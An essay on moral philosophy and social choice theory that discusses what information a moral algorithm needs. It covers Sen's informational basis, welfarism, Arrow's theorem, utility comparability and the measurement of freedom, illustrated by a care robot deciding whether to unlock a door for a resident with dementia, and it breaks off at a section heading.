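# What a Moral Algorithm Needs to Know: The Informational Basis of Moral Judgement and the Measurement of Liberty and Well-Being

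## What a moral algorithm has to be told

A moral algorithm is a procedure that takes a description of a situation and the actions available in it, and returns a moral verdict or a ranking of those actions. It need not run on a computer. Classical utilitarianism, for example, adds up everyone's well-being under each action and selects the action with the largest total. Every moral algorithm uses some facts about the situation and leaves out the rest. The facts that can affect a moral rule's verdicts are its *informational basis*, a term that goes back to the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen.

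Someone who builds a machine to judge actions has to specify which facts it will use, while a human judge can be vague about this. Liberty and well-being are two obvious candidates, but they are also among the hardest to turn into something a machine could compute.

### Ruling facts out

Sen (1986), in *Information and invariance in normative choice*, proposed that we can understand a principle by the information it demands and the information it "rules out", meaning the information it keeps from bearing directly on the choice. Majority voting is an example from Sen (2011), in *The Informational Basis of Social Choice*. Suppose 60 people mildly favour a new road and 40 people would lose their homes to it. Majority rule takes in two numbers, 60 and 40, and approves the road. If instead the 60 badly needed the road and the 40 merely disliked the look of it, the numbers would be the same, and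 so would the verdict. The wording of majority rule doesn't mention how strongly people feel, but the rule excludes that information by taking only vote counts as input. Sen observed that principles usually imply their informational limits without stating them.

An *invariance requirement* makes such a limit explicit. It requires a verdict to stay the same when facts of a stated kind change, which excludes those facts from the judgement. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, described such conditions as making types of information "inadmissible", and used the idea to compare utilitarianism, John Rawls's theory of justice, principles of liberty, and "historical" theories such as Robert Nozick's, in which it matters how people came by what they have. Sen traced the philosophical roots to Kant and the demand that we judge similar cases alike. On its own, that demand rules out almost nothing,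 since any two cases differ in some way. It becomes a real constraint when someone specifies which differences count, because no other difference can then justify a different verdict.

Economists first used the term narrowly. For d'Aspremont and Gevers (1976), an informational basis was an invariance axiom about how far one can measure and compare people's utilities. Fleurbaey (2003), in *On the informational basis of social choice*, widened it to facts of any sort, including talents, handicaps, personal responsibility and what is feasible, by means of a *data filter*. Let *e* be a complete description of a case and let *x* and *y* be two alternatives in it. The filter *f* keeps whatever is relevant to ranking *x* against *y* and discards the rest. The rule must then satisfy:

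*f*(*e*, *x*, *y*) = *f*(*e*′, *x*′, *y*′) ⇒ (*x* is at least as good as *y* in *e* ⇔ *x*′ is at least as good as *y*′ in *e*′)

If two cases look the same after filtering, the rule has to rank the alternatives the same way in both. For majority rule, the filter *f* returns the number of people on each side. Moral theories use filters that fall between two extremes. A filter that keeps everything puts no constraint on the rule, while one that keeps nothing forces the rule to call any two alternatives equally good, because nothing remains to tell *x* from *y*.

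### The locked door

Suppose a woman with early dementia lives in her own house with a home-care robot. At 2 a.m. she asks it to unlock the front door so she can go for a walk. The robot can unlock the door, refuse, or go with her.

What might one want to know before judging these three actions? There is the risk of a fall, which presumably differs between a walk alone and a walk with the robot. There is her distress, both now and after a refusal. There is the wish itself: she wants to go, whatever comes of it. There is her competence, in the sense of whether she can understand and weigh what a walk at that hour involves. She may have consented earlier, perhaps before the diagnosis, to a locked door at night. And it may matter who locked it: the resident herself, her daughter, or a care company that locks every client's door at ten. (One could go on. Is it raining? Has she taken night walks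 all her life?)

These facts concern different aspects of her. Sen's 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, distinguish two perspectives on a person, her well-being and her agency, and hold that neither can be reduced to the other. The fall and the distress bear on how her life goes for her, while the wish and the earlier consent bear, at least in part, on her standing as someone who makes decisions.

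### Four steps to a verdict

Between the resident's request and the robot's verdict lie four steps:

1. **Raw observation.** Camera frames, sound, the state of the lock, the clock.
2. **Description of the situation.** "The resident is at the front door in slippers and is asking to go out. The door is locked. It is raining."
3. **Morally relevant quantities.** Whatever the rule takes as input: a probability of injury, a measure of the resident's options, a yes or no for valid consent.
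4. **The rule.** A function from those quantities to a verdict or a ranking.

Fleurbaey's filter applies at the third step, but information can be lost at any step, and a distinction lost at one step cannot be recovered later. If the description leaves out who locked the door, no rule can take account of it. Even the first step involves choosing what to leave out. *Objectivity and Position* (Sen 1992) starts from the point that what we observe depends on where we stand, while objectivity seems to require that some features of the observer make no difference. It is hard to say which features. The verdict on the locked door should presumably not depend on which of two cameras recorded the scene, but it is much less clear whether it may depend on the observer being the resident's daughter.

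Nearly everyone would accept the rule "do not restrict liberty without good reason", but applied to the description from step two, it does not settle what the robot should do. One problem is deciding what counts as a restriction. A refusal takes nothing away from the resident if the comparison is with the door as the robot found it, but compared with a house that has no lock, it keeps her in and the robot is a party to that. Going along might also be a restriction, given that she asked to walk and not for company. The rule also leaves open whether a good reason is a 2 per cent chance of a fall, a 20 per cent chance, or an instruction from her daughter. Two people can sincerely endorse the rule, fill in step three differently, and send the robot opposite commands. The rule does put the burden of proof on whoever restricts, but the robot cannot apply even that part until it can recognise a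 restriction.

"Liberty" is ambiguous in that rule, so it helps to distinguish freedom from liberties. *Freedom* is the extent of what a person is able to do, or is not prevented from doing. (Theories differ on which. If the resident's legs gave out, she would be less able to walk, though nobody would be preventing her.) *Liberties* are particular freedoms that have special protection, such as movement, speech or control of one's own body. Freedom comes in amounts, so a gain in one place might make up for a loss in another, but this need not be true of liberties. *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979) describes Rawls's theory as giving basic liberties priority over other goods and permitting no trade between them and economic or social gain. A robot that keeps the door locked and offers the resident forty new films has perhaps increased her freedom, on some way of counting, but it has still interfered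 with her liberty of movement.

### A court changes its filter

British judges have recently had to fill in step three for people in a position much like the resident's. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids depriving anyone of liberty except on specified grounds and by a lawful procedure. In *Cheshire West* (2014), a majority of the UK Supreme Court adopted an "acid test" for people who lack the mental capacity to decide on their own living arrangements. Under this two-input test, such a person was deprived of liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave.

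The UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) overruled it unanimously on 2 June 2026. Most of the judges' criticisms concern facts that the acid test excluded: whether the person complied or objected, how normal the setting was (for instance, whether she lived in her own home), whether limits came from her own medical condition rather than from coercion, and the purpose of the confinement. All of these now count, along with the type, duration and effects of the measures, and no single factor is decisive. The judges also distinguished the legal capacity to decide about care from the ability to give valid consent to confinement, which the older approach had treated as the same. A person may lack that capacity and still give or withhold valid consent, provided she is aware enough of her situation to know, and to communicate, whether she is happy with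 it.

Suppose the resident lacks legal capacity, and the robot watches her day and night behind a locked door. Under the 2014 test, she is deprived of her liberty whether she minds or not. Under the 2026 approach, the answer depends on how she usually feels about the door, what tonight's request reveals about that, and why someone locked it. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) reprints passages of the judgment acknowledging that some of the people affected communicate only through sounds or gestures, and that it can be difficult to establish whether they agree to their care. Where there is serious doubt, nobody may infer consent. Three charities that intervened in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations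 of liberty and valid consent*. Their worry is understandable, because Article 5 entitles a person whom the law regards as deprived of liberty to a lawful procedure and a speedy court review, and the crude 2014 test secured those safeguards even for people whose contentment others might misread. So it can be dangerous to ask an official, or a robot, to judge a fact even when that fact is morally relevant.

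### Relevant, measurable, obtainable

That last point depends on distinguishing three questions that people often confuse: which facts matter, how anyone could measure them, and whether a given machine can obtain them. In Fleurbaey's example of what goes wrong when they are confused, a planner wants to maximise total well-being but learns that the available data show only who is better off than whom, not by how much. Those data would be enough for a rule that always favours the worst-off person. Fleurbaey thinks the planner should keep the original aim anyway, accept that it will be hard to carry out, and try to collect the missing data. Invariance requirements are meant to discard irrelevant facts, and a fact can be relevant even when the data on it are missing.

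For the locked door the three questions come apart like this:

| Fact that might matter | A possible measure | Can the robot get it at 2 a.m.? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a fall | Probability of injury on a short walk, alone and accompanied | Roughly, from past falls and the way she walks |
| Distress | Voice, face, heart rate, her own report | Now, yes; after a refusal, only as a forecast |
| The wish | What she asks for, and whether she keeps asking | Yes |
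| Competence | Whether she can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information | Poorly; this is normally a matter for a trained assessor |
| Earlier consent | A signed care plan or a recorded conversation | Only if someone stored it where the robot can read it |
| Who locked the door | The lock's log | Often, though a log rarely records why |

If the engineers find that consent records are usually missing and drop consent from step three, their robot will behave exactly like one whose designers believe that consent is morally irrelevant. If they keep consent in the rule, the robot can detect that a record is missing and at least ask the resident or telephone someone. When the facts it needs are unobtainable, as they may be at 2 a.m., the robot will have to act on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. But nobody can tell whether a proxy is good without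 first knowing what it stands in for.

Tests of language models have the same problem. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) complained in *Discerning What Matters* that most such tests use stories whose writers have already picked out the facts that matter. In terms of the four steps, the model starts at step two with much of step three already done. They scored five tasks separately: spotting relevant features, weighting them, giving reasons for them, reaching an overall judgement, and noticing what information is missing. On 12 published stories, the six models they tested did at least as well as non-expert humans on every task. On new stories that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several of the models were significantly worse than humans at finding them.

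Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, reached a more optimistic result and suspected that poor methods explain some of the earlier pessimism. To test for invariance, they gave eight models 1,000 short moral cases, first clean and then with added noise in the form of emotional anecdotes, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. The similarity in meaning between clean and noisy lists averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases. A much smaller, older model scored around or below that lower level in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure. Because the test compares a model's answers with one another and not with those of humans, it cannot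 show whether newer models would have done better in the 2025 experiment.

The paper acknowledges that passing the test is necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient, since a model that gave the same boilerplate answer to every case would score perfectly. The test also assumes an answer to the first question, because the experimenters had to decide which details were irrelevant before they could check whether those details changed a model's answer. A stray chat history is easy to classify as irrelevant, but there is dispute over whether the name of the person who locked the door is relevant.

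Five views give different answers. Welfarists hold that the goodness of a state of affairs depends only on how well off the individuals in it are, so for them the lock matters only through its effect on the well-being of the resident and others. Some theorists of freedom would count the courses of action open to her, without asking how good they are. Sen and other defenders of the capability approach reply that options matter according to their worth, and would look at her real opportunities to live in ways she has reason to value. Those who treat rights, consent and intention as separate inputs hold that her agreement, or the robot's purpose in refusing, can change the verdict even when her well-being and options stay the same. Some philosophers doubt that any fixed list of inputs is enough, because a fact that counts in favour of opening the door tonight might count against it tomorrow.

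## The view that only well-being counts

Welfarists would let the robot at the locked door consider the risk of a fall, the resident's distress, the pleasure of a walk, and even how she feels about whoever locked the door. They exclude only facts that make no difference to how well off anyone is. Their best argument for excluding those facts starts from the question of what could make one state of affairs better than another if nobody is better off in it.

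Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's *In Defense of Welfarism* (2002) turns this thought into a condition they call *minimal individual goodness*, which they credit to the political philosopher Robert Goodin. Under this condition, one alternative can be better than another only if at least one person is better off in it. A rule that violates the condition may recommend what they call "empty gestures", changes that benefit nobody and may harm someone.

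Suppose everyone is exactly as well off in *x* as in *y*. Then neither alternative is better, because nobody is better off in one than in the other. A rule that ranks every pair of alternatives must therefore rank these two as equally good. Economists call this requirement *Pareto indifference*, after Vilfredo Pareto. It seems harmless because it applies only when every person is equally well off in both alternatives, which almost never happens. It therefore seems possible to accept it and still let consent or liberty count in all other cases.

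Not without giving up something else. Blackorby and colleagues prove that Pareto indifference leads all the way to welfarism once one adds two assumptions. The rule must be able to rank the alternatives whatever people's well-being and whatever the other facts, and its ranking of two alternatives must depend only on facts about those two. (The second assumption, *independence*, doesn't exclude facts of any particular kind. Consent may count, as long as it is a fact about one of the two alternatives.)

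The locked door illustrates the proof. Let *x* be keeping the door locked and *y* unlocking it, and suppose that a rule ranks *x* above *y* when the resident agreed to the lock last year. There are two more alternatives, *z* and *w*, in which the resident never agreed to anything. Everyone is as well off in *z* as in *x*, and as well off in *w* as in *y*. By Pareto indifference, *z* ties with *x* and *w* ties with *y*, so the rule must rank *z* above *w*. In a second case, *z* and *w* are unchanged and *x* and *y* leave everyone as well off as before, but the resident never agreed to the lock. By independence, the rule still ranks *z* above *w*. The same ties hold, so it also ranks *x* above *y*, even though she did not consent.

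The same argument applies to any fact other than well-being. Anyone who wants such a fact to count must either treat matching pairs of alternatives differently in different cases, which Blackorby and colleagues think is hard to defend, or accept that a state can be better without being better for anyone. One could also reject the requirement that the rule handle every combination of facts, since some combinations look impossible. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2004), in *Multi-Profile Welfarism*, give the example of an extreme disability, which might limit how well off a person can be. They reply that the unlikely combinations are included to show how a rule behaves.

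The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, gives another argument for welfarism. He thinks that nothing matters morally in a world without conscious beings, or in a world whose beings can perceive things but can't feel happy or miserable. He concludes that in our own world things matter only through their effects on happiness and unhappiness.

The last step is the weak one. In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams (1982) distinguish two roles for utility, the economists' word for a person's well-being or satisfaction. Utility could be only an "admission condition", so that nothing matters unless it gives someone some utility, or it could also measure how much a thing matters. Ng's empty worlds support something like the first role, while welfarism requires the second. Sen and Williams concede that giving utility only the first role is awkward, because something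 could be highly valuable as long as it gave someone a trace of utility, yet worthless once that trace disappeared.

### Three parts of utilitarianism

Welfarism is a broader view than utilitarianism. Sen and Williams treat utilitarianism as a combination of welfarism, sum-ranking and consequentialism, each of which removes information.

Welfarism reduces a full description of a thousand people to a thousand numbers, one for each person's well-being. Promises, liberties and the sources of people's pleasures count only if they change one of those numbers. Sum-ranking adds the numbers up and so ignores how well-being is distributed. For two people, (5, 5) and (1, 9) both total 10. Consequentialism judges actions by the states of affairs they lead to, so it no longer matters who did what to whom. If the effects on everyone's well-being are the same, a utilitarian sees no moral difference between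 a robot that locks the resident in and a robot that leaves a door locked after somebody else has locked it.

Sen and Williams complain that, on this view, people count as individuals no more than petrol tanks do in the figures for a country's petrol consumption. Blackorby and colleagues reply that the complaint is about adding up well-being, and that a welfarist can prefer equal distributions of well-being to unequal ones. They also point out that utilitarians usually have a reason to move money from rich to poor, because an extra dollar tends to benefit a rich person less.

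### Arrow's theorem

Anyone who wants to add up well-being has to compare it between people. The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, whose *Economics of Welfare* appeared in 1920, took such comparisons for granted. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen 1999) recounts that in the 1930s Lionel Robbins persuaded economists that these comparisons had no scientific basis, on the ground that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". *Pigou's "Old" Welfare Economics, Hicks's Farewell to Welfarism, and Sen's Non-Consequentialist Economics* (Suzumura 2016) gives a milder reading of Robbins, in which people may compare well-being for themselves but can't claim that their comparisons are objectively valid for others. Economists then set about rebuilding their subject without comparisons between people.

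In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked what a rule could do with the information that remained, namely each person's ranking of the alternatives. The rule was to turn these into one ranking for the whole group, complete and free of cycles. Arrow set four conditions:

1. *Unrestricted domain.* The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. *Pareto.* If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, the rule ranks *x* above *y*.
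3. *Independence.* The rule's ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how people rank *x* and *y*, whatever they think of *z*.
4. *Non-dictatorship.* There is no one person whose strict preferences the rule always follows, regardless of everybody else.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four if there are at least three alternatives and a finite group of two or more people. Majority voting, for instance, fails the first. Suppose one person ranks *x* over *y* over *z*, a second ranks *y* over *z* over *x*, and a third ranks *z* over *x* over *y*. Two of the three prefer *x* to *y*, two prefer *y* to *z*, and two prefer *z* to *x*, so majority preferences form a cycle.

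Sen blames the result on a shortage of information. Arrow's conditions, together with the ban on comparing people, leave only rules that resemble voting. Voting may suit an election or a committee, but ballots don't show who is badly off or, as in the vote on the new road, who has more to lose. They also leave out anyone who doesn't vote.

### Which numbers mean something

Sen's remedy, published in 1970, was the *social welfare functional*, a rule that takes a number *u*(*x*, *i*) for how well off each person *i* is in each alternative *x* and returns a ranking of the alternatives. Such numbers can look more informative than they are. Twenty degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature, so a sensible rule about when to wear a coat shouldn't depend on which scale is used. The functional therefore has to meet an invariance requirement, which Roberts (2006) sets out in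 detail in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. One specifies which rescalings of the numbers leave the real information unchanged, and the ranking must stay the same under all of them. The fewer comparisons between people one considers meaningful, the more rescalings this requirement covers.

Ann and Ben face two alternatives, *x* = (1, 5) and *y* = (3, 4), where the first number is Ann's well-being and the second is Ben's. The sums are 6 and 7, so a utilitarian prefers *y*. The minimums are 1 and 3, so *maximin*, which ranks alternatives by the well-being of the worst-off person, also ranks *y* higher.

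Now suppose that nothing fixes the size of Ben's units relative to Ann's. Ben's numbers can then be multiplied by 10 without changing any fact. This gives *x* = (1, 50) and *y* = (3, 40), with sums of 51 and 43, so utilitarianism now ranks *x* higher. Adding 10 to Ann's numbers instead gives *x* = (11, 5) and *y* = (13, 4). The sums are 16 and 17, so utilitarianism still ranks *y* higher, but the minimums are 5 and 4, so maximin now ranks *x* higher.

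So ranking by the sum requires common units, while ranking by the minimum, or maximin, requires only comparisons of who is worse off than whom. Squaring all four original numbers gives (1, 25) for *x* and (9, 16) for *y*. The minimum is still higher in *y*, but the sum is now higher in *x*, at 26 compared with 25.

Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility remains even if one knows how strongly each person prefers one thing to another, as long as one still can't compare well-being between people. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, show why. When a rule compares *x* with *y*, independence lets it use only each person's well-being numbers for those two alternatives. Changing the unit and zero of Ann's scale alone can turn her two numbers into any other two in the same order, so they show only which alternative is better for her. Measuring the strength of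 her preference would require a comparison with a third alternative, which the rule can't use.

The table gives the main cases. The rules in the last column are those that satisfy both Arrow's conditions, adapted to numbers, and the further conditions mentioned there.

| What one can compare | Example of a meaningful statement | Rescalings that must not change the verdict | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
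| Orderings only | Ann is better off in *y* than in *x* | Any order-preserving change, separate for each person | None (only dictatorship, if one drops Arrow's fourth condition) |
| Cardinal, no comparison between people | Ann gains more from *x* to *y* than from *y* to *z* | A separate unit and a separate zero for each person | None, again |
| Unit comparability | Ann gains more than Ben loses | One unit for all, a separate zero for each person | Weighted sums; the plain utilitarian sum if everyone counts alike |
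| Level comparability | Ann is worse off than Ben | Any order-preserving change, the same for all | If everyone counts alike, the level at one position, such as the worst-off or the median; maximin if the worse off must get at least as much weight as the better off |
| Full comparability | Both of the last two | One unit and one zero for all, both arbitrary | The sum, maximin, and some compromises at a fixed rate |
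| Full comparability with a meaningful zero | Ann is twice as far above zero as Ben | One unit for all | Also rules that become more averse to inequality as it grows |

The entries for the sum and for weighted sums apply where the totals differ. Roberts notes that when two totals are equal, facts other than utility may still determine the ranking. *Leximin*, a refinement of maximin, breaks ties between the worst-off people in two states by comparing the second worst-off, and so on up. It needs only level comparability, but it violates the condition that small changes in well-being should not cause jumps in the ranking.

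With three or more people, full comparability may leave very little choice of rule. Suppose a rule must treat everyone alike, disregard people whom a decision does not affect, count any change that helps someone and harms nobody as an improvement, and avoid an extreme preference for inequality. According to a theorem that Blackorby and Bossert call "quite remarkable", the only rules left are leximin and those that rank options by total well-being whenever the totals differ.

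Unit comparability requires more than knowing whose gain or loss is larger. Suppose Ann loses more from a change than Ben gains, and Ben gains more than Carla. The total rises if the loss and gains are 5, 4 and 3, but falls if they are 5, 2 and 1. Roberts proves that if a rule had only a ranking of the gains and losses between the two alternatives in question, it could meet conditions like Arrow's only by giving equal weight to two people and no weight to anyone else. Utilitarians avoid this result because they construct their numbers from comparisons with other alternatives, so their scale already depends on information that independence excludes.

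On the other hand, we may not need an exact scale to reach a verdict. In Sen's example, Nero surely gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost in total, and we can say so without an exchange rate between his feelings and theirs. In the case of Ann and Ben, Ann gains 2 units and Ben loses 1 when we move from *x* to *y*. If we are sure that one of Ben's units is worth less than two of Ann's, we can conclude that the sum favours *y* without knowing the exact ratio.

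Another way out is to estimate well-being. A utilitarian who has only rankings can give each person's worst alternative 0 points, the next one 1 point, and so on, and add up the points. This is the Borda rule, a voting method from the eighteenth century. Roberts interprets it as a utilitarian's best guess from very little evidence, since without further information any step in a ranking is as likely as any other to be the larger. The rule violates independence, because the points for *x* and *y* depend on where people rank *z*.

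### Inequality

The sum and the minimum are the two rules that emerge most often from these theorems, and Sen objected to both. *Equality of What?* argues against the sum with the case of a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as a second person, whom Sen calls a "pleasure-wizard". Suppose they have 100 units of income to share, and her utility is the square root of her income while his is twice the square root of his. The sum is greatest when a little more income would add equally to either person's utility, which happens when she has 20 and he has 80. Her utility is then about 4.5 and his about 17.9, whereas an equal split would give them about 7.1 and 14.1. The utilitarian division gives less income to the person who was already at a disadvantage.

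Sen's objection applies to anyone who has less total utility and would also gain less from a little more income. This need not be true of disabled people in general. Some may gain more from extra income, and a utilitarian would then favour them. The objection assumes only that being badly off should have some weight of its own, which it doesn't have in a sum of utilities. The worse-off person's claim need not always prevail.

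This counts against adding up utilities, but not against welfarism. Maximin, which uses the same information about utility, would reverse the division, giving the disabled person 80 and the wizard 20, so that both end up at about 8.9. But maximin ignores the size of gains and losses. Sen observes that it ranks (3, 2) above both (4, 1) and (10, 1), although the better-off person loses 1 in the first case and 7 in the second. Ng makes the same point with a mother of five. She can take her neediest child to a mountain resort, which leaves the five children with well-being of (10, 10, 10, 10, 9), or stay at home, which gives (900, 900, 900, 900, 8). Maximin favours the trip because the lowest well-being is then 9 rather than 8.

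Under maximin, the number of people affected doesn't matter either. Sen shows that if a rule must handle every case and respect independence, using leximin for conflicts between two people entails using it for conflicts among any number. Such a rule therefore can't give a worse-off person priority over one better-off person but not over a million.

The limits on comparison also cause difficulty for a seemingly natural compromise, a rule that favours a larger total, accepts small inequalities to get it, and becomes stricter as the gap widens. Roberts supposes that for two people (10, 10) is exactly as good as (8, 14), so that one person's loss of 2 is balanced by the other's gain of 4. Under full comparability the unit and the zero are arbitrary, so we may halve all the numbers, which gives (5, 5) and (4, 7), and then add 5. This makes (10, 10) as good as (9, 12). If we instead double the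 original numbers and subtract 10, (10, 10) is also as good as (6, 18). If we multiply them by 5 and subtract 40, it is as good as (0, 30).

In each of these pairs, the better-off person gains twice what the other loses. Under full comparability, a rule can use that rate of exchange, for example by giving the worse-off person's utility double weight. But the rate can't be two for one when the gap between them is small and five for one when it is large, because the available information isn't enough to tell a small gap from a large one. It also isn't enough to tell whether everyone is destitute or everyone is rich, because adding the same amount to all the utility numbers doesn't change that information.

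This is not a problem for utilitarians or defenders of maximin, because each rule always treats inequality the same way. Both also reject the starting point, since the sum ranks (8, 14) above (10, 10) and maximin ranks it below. It is a problem for people with the most common moral view, that some inequality is tolerable but a great deal is not. They need an independent yardstick, such as a zero point with a meaning of its own. With such a zero, one may, for example, add the square roots of people's utilities. That rule ranks (6, 18) above (10, 10) but (0, 30) below it, which fits their view.

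### Contented people and equal scores

Everything so far assumes that the numbers measure well-being correctly. Sen doubts that pleasure or the satisfaction of desires can provide such a measure, because people who live with lasting deprivation often adjust to it. A destitute person, or a wife in a society that oppresses women, may learn to enjoy small comforts and to want only what she can get. Her desires are then largely satisfied, though she remains as deprived as before. Philosophers call such desires *adaptive preferences*. In the house with the locked door, a resident who has stopped asking to go out could have them.

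Blackorby and colleagues accept the observation but deny that it refutes welfarism. They argue that we should count a person's well-being on a full account of a good life, which may include health, autonomy, liberty and friendship, or else what she would prefer if she had full information and, perhaps, autonomy. They admit in their 2004 paper that without some such account their axioms would lose much of their appeal. The reply is fair, but it makes well-being harder to assess. Information alone may not undo adaptation, since a woman can know exactly what she is missing and have stopped wanting it. The reply therefore depends heavily on the requirement of autonomy, and someone has to judge which of her wishes are autonomous. We clearly can't measure well-being in this sense just from a person's expression or her answers to a questionnaire.

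In his most direct attack on welfarism, Sen assumes perfect information about utility. In state *x*, a poor and hungry person has a utility of 40 and a rich person has 100. In *y*, the rich person gives up some food, changing the utilities to 70 and 80. In *z*, no food is transferred, but the poor person, a sadist, tortures the rich one, and the utilities are again 70 and 80. A welfarist must rank *y* and *z* as equally good, so if the transfer of food is an improvement on *x*, the torture is too. Sen concludes that we should give up Pareto indifference.

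Blackorby and colleagues reply that our horror at torture rests on what torture does to people, whereas in the example it is supposed to be no worse for the victim than losing some food and as good for the torturer as a decent meal. They add that no reasonable government would license one named person to torture another, and that a general licence would be disastrous for everyone's well-being. These are good reasons to distrust our reaction to the story, but they don't settle what to say if the figures are as stated. Ng, a fellow welfarist, insists that an ultimate moral principle must hold in every conceivable case, however unlikely. A consistent welfarist therefore has to say that *z* would be as good as *y*. The critic's position is also uncomfortable, because if *y* is better than *z*, it is better for nobody. If the figures in *z* were 71 and 81, a critic who still preferred *y* would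 be choosing a state in which both people are worse off.

Other counterexamples to welfarism don't involve torture. Rawls, whom Sen quotes, considered people who enjoy seeing others with less liberty than themselves. Welfarism has to give that enjoyment the same weight as an equally intense enjoyment of food or work. Anyone who gives it even somewhat less weight disagrees with welfarism, because the source of the enjoyment then affects the verdict. Sen also mentions equal pay for equal work. A woman may demand it because she thinks she is doing the same job as the men, whether or not she is worse off than they are.

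Ng gives the fullest welfarist answer to such cases. In *Welfarism*, Ng (1981) treats personal liberty and the ban on torture as sound principles but not basic ones, because their authority comes from their effect on well-being in the long run. A society that made exceptions whenever they seemed to increase well-being would damage people's attitudes and their relations with one another, and would end up with less well-being. According to Ng's later paper, most objections to welfarism come from mistaking such derived principles for ultimate values. The mistake is easy to make partly because people who grow up with a right come to value it for its own sake.

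Ng has several arguments that no right is ultimate. One is that we think animals have a right not to be kicked, and chairs don't, because animals feel pain. This shows that the right depends on the capacity to suffer, but, as with the empty worlds, it doesn't show that the strength of the right varies with the amount of suffering. In another argument, the Devil offers each person ten more years of life in exchange for becoming sterile. Each contract is voluntary, but if everyone signs, humanity dies out in about a century. Ng would suspend freedom of contract in this case. He adds that nobody can believe in a right that is independent of welfare "except when the outcome is disastrous", because a right independent of welfare wouldn't depend on outcomes at all.

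That last claim does not follow, because a right could have some weight of its own and still be outweighed, as a promise can be outweighed by an emergency. The right would then be one input among several, and combining utility with other facts in this way has its own problems. Ng calls this kind of pluralism unsustainable but leaves the argument to a separate paper.

Even if Ng is right that only well-being has ultimate value, a moral algorithm may need to take in more than well-being. Ng thinks it may be best in practice to treat certain rights as sacred, partly because suspending one tends to weaken people's respect for the others. A robot that locked and unlocked the front door according to its latest estimate of everyone's well-being might do worse, by welfarist standards, than one with a fixed rule against locking people in.

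## The view that freedom can be measured by counting options

A robot can follow a fixed rule against locking people in without measuring anyone's freedom, but it needs a measure when everything it can do restricts the resident in some way. Suppose the resident's daughter will accept either of two arrangements. Under one, the robot locks the front door from ten at night until six in the morning. Under the other, it never locks the door but goes with the resident whenever she leaves the house. Some theorists think the question of which arrangement leaves the resident freer has a literal answer, and that we can find it by counting what she can do, without asking how she feels or which walks are worth taking.

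### Free from what, to do what?

To count freedoms, we first need to know what a single freedom is. MacCallum (1967), in *Negative and Positive Freedom*, proposed that every claim about a person's freedom has the form "*x* is free from *y* to do *z*", where *x* is an agent, *y* is an obstacle, and *z* is something the agent might do or become. Speakers often leave out one of these parts, and listeners may fill it in differently. "Smith is free to leave the country" is true if only laws count as obstacles and no law keeps Smith in. It may be false if we also count the price of the ticket, the demands of Smith's job, or a promise to stay.

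MacCallum was arguing against a popular division of freedom into two kinds, which Isaiah Berlin had defended in 1958. *Negative* freedom is the absence of interference, and *positive* freedom is control over one's own life. According to MacCallum, both camps use the same concept of freedom but disagree about what may go in the blanks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) gives the example of a smoker whose craving makes her drive to the tobacconist's, although she will probably miss an important train. She is free if *x* is the whole woman and *y* covers only things like roadblocks, but unfree if *x* is her rational self and *y* includes the craving.

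A moral algorithm needs an input for each blank, and at the locked door all three are open to dispute. The agent could be the woman who is asking to go out tonight or, on some views of positive liberty, the more lucid self who once signed a care plan. The obstacles certainly include the lock, and perhaps her stiff knees and the rain. What she wants to do might be to walk, to walk alone, or just to get out of the house. If the robot opens the door and follows her, she can walk, but its presence prevents her from walking alone.

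### Is there such a thing as overall freedom?

Comparing the daughter's two arrangements requires combining the particular freedoms in each into a total. Several philosophers think that such a total is meaningless or useless, and Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, sets out their objections. Felix Oppenheim held that people are free or unfree to do specific things, with respect to specific other people, and that overall freedom doesn't exist. Ronald Dworkin argued that freedom isn't a commodity that one person can have more of than another. Dworkin and Will Kymlicka also saw no reason to want a measure of it, because on their view we care about certain freedoms, such as speech and conscience, and not about freedom as such. If it is important that the resident can go for walks, that is already a reason to open the door, without any claim about her total freedom.

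The philosopher Ian Carter has given the best-known reply. Carter (1999), in *A measure of freedom*, claims that freedom has *non-specific* value, meaning value that doesn't derive from the value of being free to do this or that particular thing. Cote finds four arguments for this claim in the book:

- People who have just left prison are glad to be free before they have any particular use for their freedom in mind.
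- Freedom resembles money. Our aims change, and someone who doesn't yet know what she will want has reason to keep many options open.
- Liberals want the state to be neutral between views of the good life, so they can't let it decide which options are the valuable ones.
- Freedom is a necessary part of autonomy, which includes the capacity to take risks, compromise, or stick to a principle.

These arguments support different conclusions. Autonomy may require only an adequate range of options, so further options would add nothing. The comparison with money is imperfect, because a dollar will buy whatever its owner turns out to want, while a particular option is useful only to someone who wants to take it. Not knowing our future aims is a reason to keep the options we might come to want, which is not quite the same as valuing options as such. The argument from neutrality applies most easily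 to a care robot, which may have little idea why the resident wants to go out at 2 a.m. but doesn't need to guess her reasons in order to count her options.

Carter also puts Kymlicka's argument to a new use. If we weight each of a person's options by its value and call the sum her overall freedom, Kymlicka is right that the sum is redundant, because it adds nothing to the values we started with. Carter concludes that a measure of overall freedom has to leave out the value of options, and looks for a physical quantity instead.

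Some critics reply that there can be no quantity of freedom because freedom is a relation rather than a property. But "tall" is relational too, since people are tall only compared with others, and we can still measure height. Cote points out that economists who study freedom look for a consistent ranking of the sets of options people can choose from, much as they do with preferences, without asking what sort of thing freedom is.

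### Steiner's ratio

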